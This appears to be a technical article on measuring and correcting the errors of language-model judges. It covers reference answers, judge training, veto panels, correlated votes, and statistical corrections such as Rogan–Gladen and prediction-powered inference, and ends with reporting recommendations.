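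Having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict isn't a reliable fix either. Cai and colleagues tried this with six open-source judges, without showing them any explanation. On a scale from 0 ("definitely incorrect") to 100 ("definitely correct"), the average rating of wrong answers rose from 55.5 to 61.9, and that of right answers rose from 68.5 to 74.6.

The layout of the input also made a difference. A plain explanation raised these six judges' rating of wrong answers by 22.7 points when the answer and explanation were presented as one continuous response, and by 14.1 points when they were in separate fields. Worked examples in the prompt can also shift the threshold, as the mostly-"yes" examples did for Llama-3.1-8B.

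### Giving the judge a correct answer

A reference answer lets a judge check a response without having to work out the correct answer itself. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers. One is about how a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April 2023 affects the accounts for that year. The customer pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each following March. The $21,000 total is spread evenly over the two years, at $10,500 a year, so nine months' expense is $7,875, of which $4,875 has not yet been paid. Without the reference, a judge that can't apply this accounting rule could easily accept an answer that records only the $3,000.

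The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people labelled each answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong and correct otherwise. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. The table shows the judges' average agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

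| Questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge had answered correctly | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Judge had answered incorrectly | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Without a correct reference, the judges were close to useless on questions they couldn't answer. GPT-4o's kappa on those questions was 0.16 with no reference, 0.13 with its own answer as the reference and 0.81 with the human reference. Having a judge solve the question first therefore doesn't help when it gets the question wrong.

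Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, the human references reduced both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, so TPR and TNR both rose. Making a lenient judge stricter could also raise kappa, but it would not reduce wrongful rejections. None of the five prompts raised both TPR and TNR by as much as one point.

The gain is probably somewhat overstated. The people who labelled the answers used the same references as the judge and had instructions to grade as if the references were correct. If a reference was wrong or too narrow, the labellers and the judge would tend to make the same mistake, which would count as agreement. However, the researchers had checked the references carefully, and each finance question took about an hour to write, clean and verify.

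A model can write the reference, provided that someone checks it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.61 with its verified answers as references, 0.69 with human-written references, and 0.46 with none. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, because the judges then rejected many right answers. Unchecked references can often be wrong. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4 for the 40 questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of them.

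### When the reference is correct but incomplete

Even a correct reference can lower a judge's TPR if it leaves out other acceptable answers. The judge in the fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues used the official replies as references and erred toward rejection. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar imbalance in open-ended question answering. Across 624 answers, reference-based judging made 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

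That paper suggests trusting a match with the reference and looking for other evidence when there is no match. It tested the idea on 26 answers that reference-based labels had marked incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. This is a gain in TPR, but because the test included no wrong answers, it can't show whether the facts also led judges to accept more of them.

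When many answers are acceptable, giving a judge the material an answer is based on can be more useful than giving it a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

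This was part of a broader comparison of three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a set of claims to be checked against source texts, their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The weakest judge with the source (J = 0.55) did far better than the strongest without it (J = 0.17). With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors that it found with the whole source.

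In news summarisation, where two good summaries can include different facts, a correct reference summary was a poor substitute for the article. A judge given the reference instead of the article had a balanced accuracy of 55.2%, no better than the 56.5% it had with neither. Giving the judge both was worse than giving it the article alone, and removed 82% of the improvement the article had brought in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that pointed to real errors). A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

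Kumar and colleagues also varied several inputs separately and found that different ones affected the two kinds of error. Giving the judge the source accounted for the whole gain in finding real errors. Stating the requirements for the output produced the largest drop in unfounded complaints about error-free answers. So if a judge has the source but rejects too much, a developer might do well to state the requirements before changing the judge's threshold. Making the judge cite a numbered sentence of the source for every complaint had a smaller effect, reducing unfounded complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

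### Training the judge

Training changes the model itself, unlike instructions and references. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to ignore features that make a bad answer look good. Their test, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 such features, including length, confident tone and invented citations. The judge chooses between two answers, first in their original form and then with a misleading feature added. For example, the better answer might say that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the worse one cites an authoritative-sounding book to support the opposite. The main score is the share of originally correct choices that the judge reverses when the feature is added.

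To create training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write extra bad answers that looked plausible but contained subtle errors and a prominent misleading feature. GPT-4o then checked whether the original good answer was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the new examples. The researchers first trained the judge on a small number of GPT-4o's written judgments, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the better answer.

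| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Correct choices reversed | Accuracy without added features | Accuracy with added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Same training, without the new bad answers | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Full training | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The same procedure gave a much smaller improvement without the new bad answers. Judges that output only a score also improved. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed 31.2% of its correct choices after standard training and 9.3% after the new method.

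None of this shows whether the trained judge would reject more wrong answers, because choices between two answers yield neither a TPR nor a TNR. The researchers also exclude pairs the judge got wrong from the start from the main score, to separate bias from a failure to notice mistakes. But that failure is one of the two main explanations for a low TNR, and accuracy without the added features hardly changed. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the full training raised the score from 37.1% to 49.7%, while the version without the new bad answers reached 53.4%.

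Another reason for caution is that the misleading features, which lowered the judge's accuracy before training, raised it by 5.3 points after the full training. If the judge had learned to ignore them, its accuracy should have been about the same with and without them. It may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer, because in most of the training examples they appeared only in bad answers. Such a judge could reject more right answers that are confident or well referenced, which would lower its TPR on those answers. The test can't detect this for features such as citations and tone, because it adds them only to the worse answer.

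A more direct experiment would train a judge on single answers, half of them right and half wrong, with each misleading feature equally common in both halves. It would then need to measure TPR and TNR on answers from a generator the judge hadn't seen in training. Balanced training data wouldn't be enough to show success, because a judge that learned only that half of all answers are wrong could raise its TNR by rejecting more answers, right and wrong alike. If the generator were right nine times in ten, most of those new rejections would be mistakes.

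Specialised training alone doesn't make a judge robust. Two older models fine-tuned as judges often reversed their correct choices: Prometheus-7B reversed 42.4% of them and Auto-J-13B reversed 38.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, reversed 10.2%. The general-purpose models were mostly much larger, so the comparison can't show that fine-tuning caused the higher reversal rates.

### Majority votes and vetoes

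Developers can also ask several judges and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote. This is a bad way to catch errors when the judges are lenient. Voting helps when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but a judge with a TNR of 25% accepts three out of four wrong answers. If 14 such judges made their mistakes independently, the panel's TNR would be only 4%.

Jain and colleagues therefore proposed a *minority veto*, which rejects an answer if at least n judges object. For their 14 judges' verdicts on feedback for student programs, the best value of n was 4. The table compares the real panel's results with those expected from 14 independent judges, each with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%.

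| Rule | TPR, independent judges | TNR, independent judges | TPR, measured | TNR, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (8 of 14 must accept) | 100% | 4% | | 19.2% |
| Veto by 4 | 99.8% | 48% | 95.5% | 30.9% |
| Veto by 3 | 98% | 72% | | |
| Veto by 2 | 89% | 90% | | |

If the judges' errors were independent, a veto triggered by two objections would make a panel of 14 poor judges about 90% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers. The real panel gained much less from the veto. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, or about 140 of 453 pieces, compared with about 87 for a majority vote.

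A TPR of 95.5% at that TNR is barely better than the 94% that signal detection theory predicts for the illustrative judge if it were made stricter. One judge with a higher threshold could probably have achieved most of what the veto did, at a fourteenth of the cost. But this comparison assumes that the theory holds and that a single judge can be adjusted that precisely. A veto is easy to apply even to judges that return only "valid" or "invalid".

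The veto estimated pass rates more accurately than the majority vote. Its largest error on the six labelled generators was 2.8 points, against 4.8 for the majority. Both figures come from after the researchers repaired the data by standardising labels and matching misaligned feedback, which cut missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5%. Before the repair, the majority's largest error was 14.8 points. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto because they don't count as objections, whereas in a majority vote they count against acceptance.

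There are two reasons not to expect an error of 2.8 points elsewhere. First, Jain and colleagues chose n = 4 because it gave the smallest error on these generators, so they measured the error on the same data they used to choose n. Choosing n for a new task requires human labels. Second, the two kinds of error largely cancel for generators as good as these. At the measured rates, they cancel completely when the true pass rate is 93.9%. If the same rates held for a generator that was right half the time, the panel would report a pass rate of 82%.

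Lowering n further wouldn't fix the method. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges, so even rejecting feedback on a single judge's veto would give a TNR of at most about 74%. The TPR would be at most 83.8%, which is the TPR of the strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why more votes add so little

In a July 2026 study of judges that choose between two answers, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly votes depend on each other. They used an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when an error in one vote doesn't help predict an error in the next, and 1 when all the votes on an item are right or wrong together. When they sampled the same judge repeatedly on the LLMBar comparisons, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

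One model of a panel gives each item its own probability of a correct vote. If the correlation between votes (ρ) is high, most items have a probability near 0 or 1, so extra votes usually repeat the first one. On LLMBar, this model predicted the accuracy of panels of repeated votes with a typical error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points when votes were assumed to be independent.

The same formula gives a rough check on the minority veto. With ρ at 0.7, and 14 judges that each have a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, it predicts a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 31% for a veto by four, almost exactly the measured rates. It is less accurate for the majority vote, predicting a TNR of 25% where Jain and colleagues measured 19.2%. The real judges also varied in their individual rates, so 0.7 is only a rough indication of how strongly their errors were linked.

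Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also performed worse than they would if the judges' errors were independent, at least when all the judges received the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that a specialised decision model had made on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. Across the paper's datasets, the middle verdict of the three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, and it was up to 12.8 points worse. The researchers picked that single judge after seeing the results, which favours it, but a developer with a labelled sample could make a similar choice.

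Despite these results, a second judge may still be useful. A judge from a different model family than the generator is less likely to share the generator's mistakes, and a judge with different evidence could catch errors that the rest of a panel misses. For example, a judge checking the advice to write `x = y` and then `y = x` could run the two lines and find that both variables end up as 7, no matter how many other judges found the explanation convincing.

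Judges can also be combined through debate. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges exchange arguments for up to three rounds, and pairs of unequal ability improved most compared with the first round. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, a much stronger judge, reached 89.7% accuracy together, but GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0% alone, so the debate may have done little more than lead the weaker judge to adopt the stronger one's verdicts. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from verdicts that became readable in later rounds, because the software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for the first answer. The researchers didn't log how often this happened.

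## Can scores from an over-accepting judge be corrected?

Anyone who knows a judge's TPR and TNR can estimate the true pass rate from the measured one, but the correction doesn't change any individual verdict. Suppose the illustrative judge (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) accepts 939 of 1,000 answers. The corrected estimate is that about 900 are right, but it doesn't identify which of the accepted answers are the 75 wrong ones. The correction can help a developer choose between generators, but it doesn't stop a student from receiving feedback B.

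### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The measured pass rate equals (1 − TNR) + J × θ, where θ is the true pass rate and J is TPR + TNR − 1. Solving for θ gives

θ = (measured pass rate + TNR − 1) ÷ J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the illustrative judge, the formula corrects a measured pass rate of 93.9% to (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.21, or 90%, and one of 85.5% to 50%.

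The correction is less reliable when J is small, because dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the two rates. The table shows the corrected pass rate when one of the rates is slightly off.

| Rates used in the correction | Measured 85.5% (truth 50%) | Measured 93.9% (truth 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% (correct) | 50% | 90% |
| TPR 96%, TNR 20% | 34% | 87% |
| TPR 96%, TNR 30% | 60% | 92% |
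| TPR 94%, TNR 25% | 55% | 99% |
| TPR 98%, TNR 25% | 46% | 82% |

A five-point error in the TNR is ordinary, since measuring it on 100 labelled wrong answers gives a margin of error of ±8.5 points. When the generator is right half the time, that error moves the estimate by 10 to 16 points. When the generator is right 90% of the time, errors in the TNR matter much less and errors in the TPR much more. A one-point error in the TNR shifts the estimate by about (1 − θ) ÷ J points, and a one-point error in the TPR shifts it by about θ ÷ J. A developer with a good generator therefore needs an accurate estimate of the TPR above all, even though it is the low TNR that makes the judge bad.

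### Margins of error and the labelling budget

Lee and colleagues (November 2025) give a confidence interval that allows for errors in the two rates as well as in the measured pass rate. It rests on this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR) ÷ m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the measured pass rate on n answers. The calibration set, graded by both people and the judge, contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

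Suppose the illustrative judge grades 1,000 new answers, and the calibration set has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The margin on the corrected pass rate is ±9.8 points if the generator is right 90% of the time, and ±23 points if it is right half the time. In the 90% case, a naive interval that ignored calibration and used only the 1,000 verdicts would be about 93.9% ± 1.5 points, which excludes the true rate. In simulations with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, Lee and colleagues found that their corrected interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, while the naive interval almost never did, except at a few pass rates.

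Correction can make a single estimate worse. At a true pass rate of 90%, the illustrative judge's uncorrected figure is only 3.9 points too high, while the corrected figure has a standard error of 5.0 points. At 50%, correction helps considerably, because the uncorrected figure is 35.5 points too high and the corrected figure has a standard error of 11.7 points.

Lee and colleagues also propose a rule for dividing the labelling budget after a small pilot:

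m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − TNR) ÷ (1 − TPR)]

They derive it for judges whose TPR and TNR are both close to 100%, and it can go wrong for a judge that accepts most wrong answers. If the generator is right half the time, the rule tells the illustrative judge's developer to spend 42% of the labels on wrong answers. The best share, from the variance formula, is 69%. With 200 labels and unlimited verdicts, the margin is ±24 points under the rule, ±22 with an equal split and ±21 with the best one. The rule fails here because it treats the measured pass rate, 85.5%, as if it were close to the true one. At a true pass rate of 90%, it gives nearly the right answer (22% instead of 20%). For a lenient judge, it is safer to use

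m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1 − θ) ÷ θ × √[TNR(1 − TNR) ÷ (TPR(1 − TPR))]

with the pilot's rates and a first corrected estimate of θ.

A developer could also skip the judge and estimate the pass rate directly from the human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a better estimate with the same number of labels. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be at least 85% when the generator is right half the time, and at least 93% when it is right 90% of the time. The illustrative judge is far from meeting this condition. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena's human preferences met it either, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of preferences.

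The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is that one calibration set can work for many generators. The calibration set and the new material can have different shares of correct answers, as long as the judge's TPR and TNR are the same in both.

### Solving for every generator and judge at once

Jain and colleagues make the same assumption in a method that handles all their generators and judges together. It starts from a 14-by-14 table, with a row for each generator and a column for each judge. Each cell holds the share of that generator's feedback that the judge accepted. The method estimates 42 unknowns: 14 true pass rates, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs. For any guess at the unknowns, the measured-pass-rate formula predicts all 196 cells.

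A computer search then adjusts the guesses to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible.

- The prediction loss grows as the predicted acceptance rates move away from the observed ones.
- The calibration loss grows as the guesses move away from what human labels have shown. It covers the pass rates of the labelled generators, with a weight of 2, the judges' TPRs, with a weight of 1, and their TNRs, with a weight of 10.

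A developer can evaluate a new generator without having anyone label its output. All the judges grade the output, and the developer adds a row to the table and runs the search again.

The calibration loss is essential because acceptance rates alone don't determine how accurate the generators and judges are. If two generators are right 90% and 50% of the time, the illustrative judge accepts 93.9% and 85.5% of their answers. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 46% would accept the same shares if the generators were right 95% and 75% of the time. Halving every generator's share of wrong answers and raising every judge's TNR to match leaves every acceptance rate unchanged. Choosing between such solutions requires human labels. Jain and colleagues start the search from nearly perfect judges, and found that without labels the search often produced pass rates that were too high.

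They chose the weights by trying many combinations, and take the large weight on the TNR as confirmation that correcting the low TNR is critical. The large weight may also be needed because the acceptance rates contain so little information about the TNR. When 93% of a generator's feedback is valid, a ten-point change in a judge's TNR moves its acceptance rate by only 0.7 points, while the same change in its TPR moves it by 9.3, so the prediction loss would barely change even if the TNR estimate were badly wrong.

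With no labelled generators, the method's largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one, the method matched the best voting rule, and with five, that error fell to 1.2 points. Missing verdicts made almost no difference.

The fall in largest error from 15.8 to 1.2 looks bigger than it is because the two figures are calculated differently. The 15.8 figure is the largest of six errors, one for each labelled generator, when none is used for calibration. When five are used, each test measures the error only on the sixth, and 1.2 is the average of six such errors. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest of six is typically about twice the size of an average one.

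The labelled generators are also much alike, with pass rates between 86.5% and 95.4%. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each generator matches the average of the other five gives a mean error of 2.3 points, which is a fairer comparison for 1.2 than 15.8 is. However, the guess misses by 7.0 points on GPT-4. With four or five generators for calibration, even the regression's worst result beat the best voting rule, whose largest error was 4.4 points on the same unrepaired data. The judges' verdicts therefore do add useful information. It is unknown whether the method would work on a generator that is right half the time, and the search for the best weights probably used the same six generators.

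### When the rates change with the generator

Jain and colleagues call the idea that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every generator "a strong assumption". It often fails, since judges reject fewer of a strong generator's mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results when a developer measures the rates on one generator and uses them to correct the score of another:

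error = [θ × (change in TPR) − (1 − θ) × (change in TNR)] ÷ J

The changes are measured from the labelled generator to the new one, θ is the new generator's true pass rate, and J is the judge's value on the labelled generator. In the study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, one judge rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong mathematical answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. Suppose the judge's TPR was 90% for both generators and the strong generator's true pass rate was 50%. Correcting the strong generator's score with the judge's rates on the weak generator would give a pass rate of 94%.

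Correction is least reliable for comparisons between generators. If both scores are corrected with the same rates, the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by J. Dividing by J restores a true difference that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges any difference the judge has created by treating the two generators unequally.

Fiedler tested this with real answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning after Fiedler removed the final answer letter. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. The table shows the biology results. Fiedler reports the estimates as medians from repeated resampling, so the differences don't always match exactly.

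| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's TPR | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Judge's TNR | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| Judge's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Measured pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected, with Qwen's rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Corrected, with each generator's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

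Gemma was the better generator, but the judge's raw scores put it well behind Qwen. Correcting the scores with the same rates for both generators more than doubled the error and gave a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points, which wrongly showed Qwen as clearly better. Using each generator's own rates removed that false certainty, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was so wide that it gave almost no information about which was better. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the ranking.

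The comparison reversed because the judge's TPR differed by 24 points between the two generators, not because of over-acceptance. Its TNR was low for both and differed by only 5 points. Part of the TPR gap may come from the set-up, in which Mistral Large had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but the true label depended only on the final answer. If the judge rejected a correct answer because its reasoning was thin, that would count as a wrongful rejection even if the judge had assessed the reasoning properly.

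Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator and checking whether the difference, ΔJ, could plausibly be zero. In biology it clearly wasn't. But an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

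Some of the variation between generators may come from features a developer can measure. Lee and colleagues suggest, for example, estimating the judge's rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then averaging. This would help if one generator simply wrote longer answers than another, but not if a stronger generator made subtler mistakes at every length.

### Labelling some answers from each generator

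Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels on a random sample of answers from the generator under test, so it doesn't assume that the judge's rates carry over from one generator to another. The judge grades both the sample and the remaining answers. The developer subtracts the human pass rate on the sample from the judge's, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result is unbiased however bad the judge is.

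A bad judge still adds noise, so Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The estimate uses only human labels when λ is 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. This λ is about θ(1 − θ)J ÷ [p(1 − p)] when there are far more judged answers than labelled ones.

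Suppose people label 200 answers and find 52% correct. The illustrative judge accepts 87% of those 200 and 85.5% of thousands of others, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest. For this judge λ is about 0.42, so the corrected estimate is 52% + 0.42 × (85.5% − 87%), or about 51.4%.

The table compares the methods using the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues. It assumes 200 human labels, a generator that is right half the time and unlimited verdicts from the judge. The last column uses Claude Opus 4.8's rates on computer-use agents, a TPR of 91.1% and a TNR of 88.9%.

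| Method | 95% margin, illustrative judge | 95% margin, Claude Opus 4.8's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±22.2 points | ±5.2 points |
| PPI | ±7.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.6 points | ±4.2 points |

Unlimited verdicts from the illustrative judge are worth only about 20 extra human labels. The same number of verdicts from a judge as good as Claude Opus 4.8 would be worth more than 350. PPI++ protects a developer from a bad judge mostly by giving its verdicts little weight. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), in large samples a PPI++ estimate never has a higher variance than an estimate from human labels alone.

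On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72.3% of Gemma's answers, more than twice the true pass rate of 33.4%. PPI++ estimated the pass rate at 36.7%, with an interval from 29.2% to 44.8% that contains the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was 1.9%, even though it used the judge's accuracy rates on Gemma's own answers and twice as many labels in total as PPI++.

The drawback is that every new generator needs its own labels, because the gap between the judge's pass rate and the human pass rate depends on the share of answers that are right. Fiedler shows that PPI++ works with labels from another generator only if λ is set to 1 ÷ J, which turns it back into the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A developer also can't add extra wrong answers to the sample, as is legitimate when measuring a TNR, unless the calculation accounts for them.

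PPI++ also missed the actual gap in biology. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval started at 5.9. With the other judge, the estimate was 13.7. An unlucky choice of calibration questions is a likely explanation, because both judges used the same ones and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled sample when J is low.

### Using rough knowledge of the judge

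Developers often have a rough idea of a judge's rates from earlier work, but are too unsure of them to treat them as fixed. In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (April 2026) use this rough knowledge to set limits on the rates, for example that the TNR lies between 20% and 30%. Their method also needs a small set of human-labelled outputs from the generator under test.

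The method picks the combination of pass rate, TPR and TNR, within the limits, that makes the observed data most probable. The data are the four outcome counts in the labelled set (true and false positives and negatives) and the number of answers the judge accepted in the much larger set that only the judge has graded.

Limits on the judge's TPR and TNR alone still leave a wide range of possible true pass rates. If the illustrative judge's measured pass rate is 85.5%, its TPR is between 95% and 97%, and its TNR is between 20% and 30%, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Human labels are needed to narrow that range. The limits keep the search from choosing judge rates that look right only because the labelled set is small.

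Shen and colleagues found that without limits, the method did about as well as PPI++. With correct limits, its mean squared error was clearly lower, especially when there were few labels or the judge was poor. Incorrect limits introduced bias. When the assumed rates were far from the true ones, narrow limits could make the method as bad as PPI++ or worse. Wider limits were somewhat less precise but more robust to such errors.

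Shen and colleagues also borrowed limits from a different dataset. A small model classified online comments as toxic or not, Llama-3.1-8B judged the classifications, and people labelled 50 of them. The limits came from the same pair of models on a hate-speech dataset. The method again beat PPI++, but this was an easy case because the models stayed the same and the judge's accuracy barely changed. Its TNR was 93.9% on one dataset and 94.8% on the other, and its TPR was 94.7% and 93.7%. (They count a failure as the positive case, so their TPR is the TNR here.) A developer who borrowed limits from a different generator would need to make them wide enough for changes like the fall from 68% to 17%, and they would then rule out very little.

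### What an evaluation should report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for evaluations that use a judge. Together with the results above, it suggests that a published pass rate should come with the following information:

- Whether the figure is raw or corrected, and by which method. Giving the raw figure as well lets readers apply a different correction.
- Which generators the human-labelled answers came from, how many of those answers were right and wrong, and whether people labelled a random sample. PPI++ depends on a random sample, and Rogan–Gladen on stable rates.
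- The judge's TPR, TNR and J, each with a confidence interval.
- What the interval around the pass rate covers. An interval based only on the number of judged answers leaves out the error in the judge's rates, which may be the largest part.
- For a comparison, J for each generator and an interval for ΔJ. If one set of labels served for both generators, the report should justify that choice.

If both generators answered the same questions, the calculation should also pair their answers by question, because some questions are harder for both and pairing removes the noise this causes.

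When J is low or ΔJ is large, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimate that gives the best result. With the same judge and the same biology questions, the estimates of Gemma's lead were −33.0, −12.7, −0.2 and +14.9 points, so a researcher who reported only one of them could have declared either model the winner.
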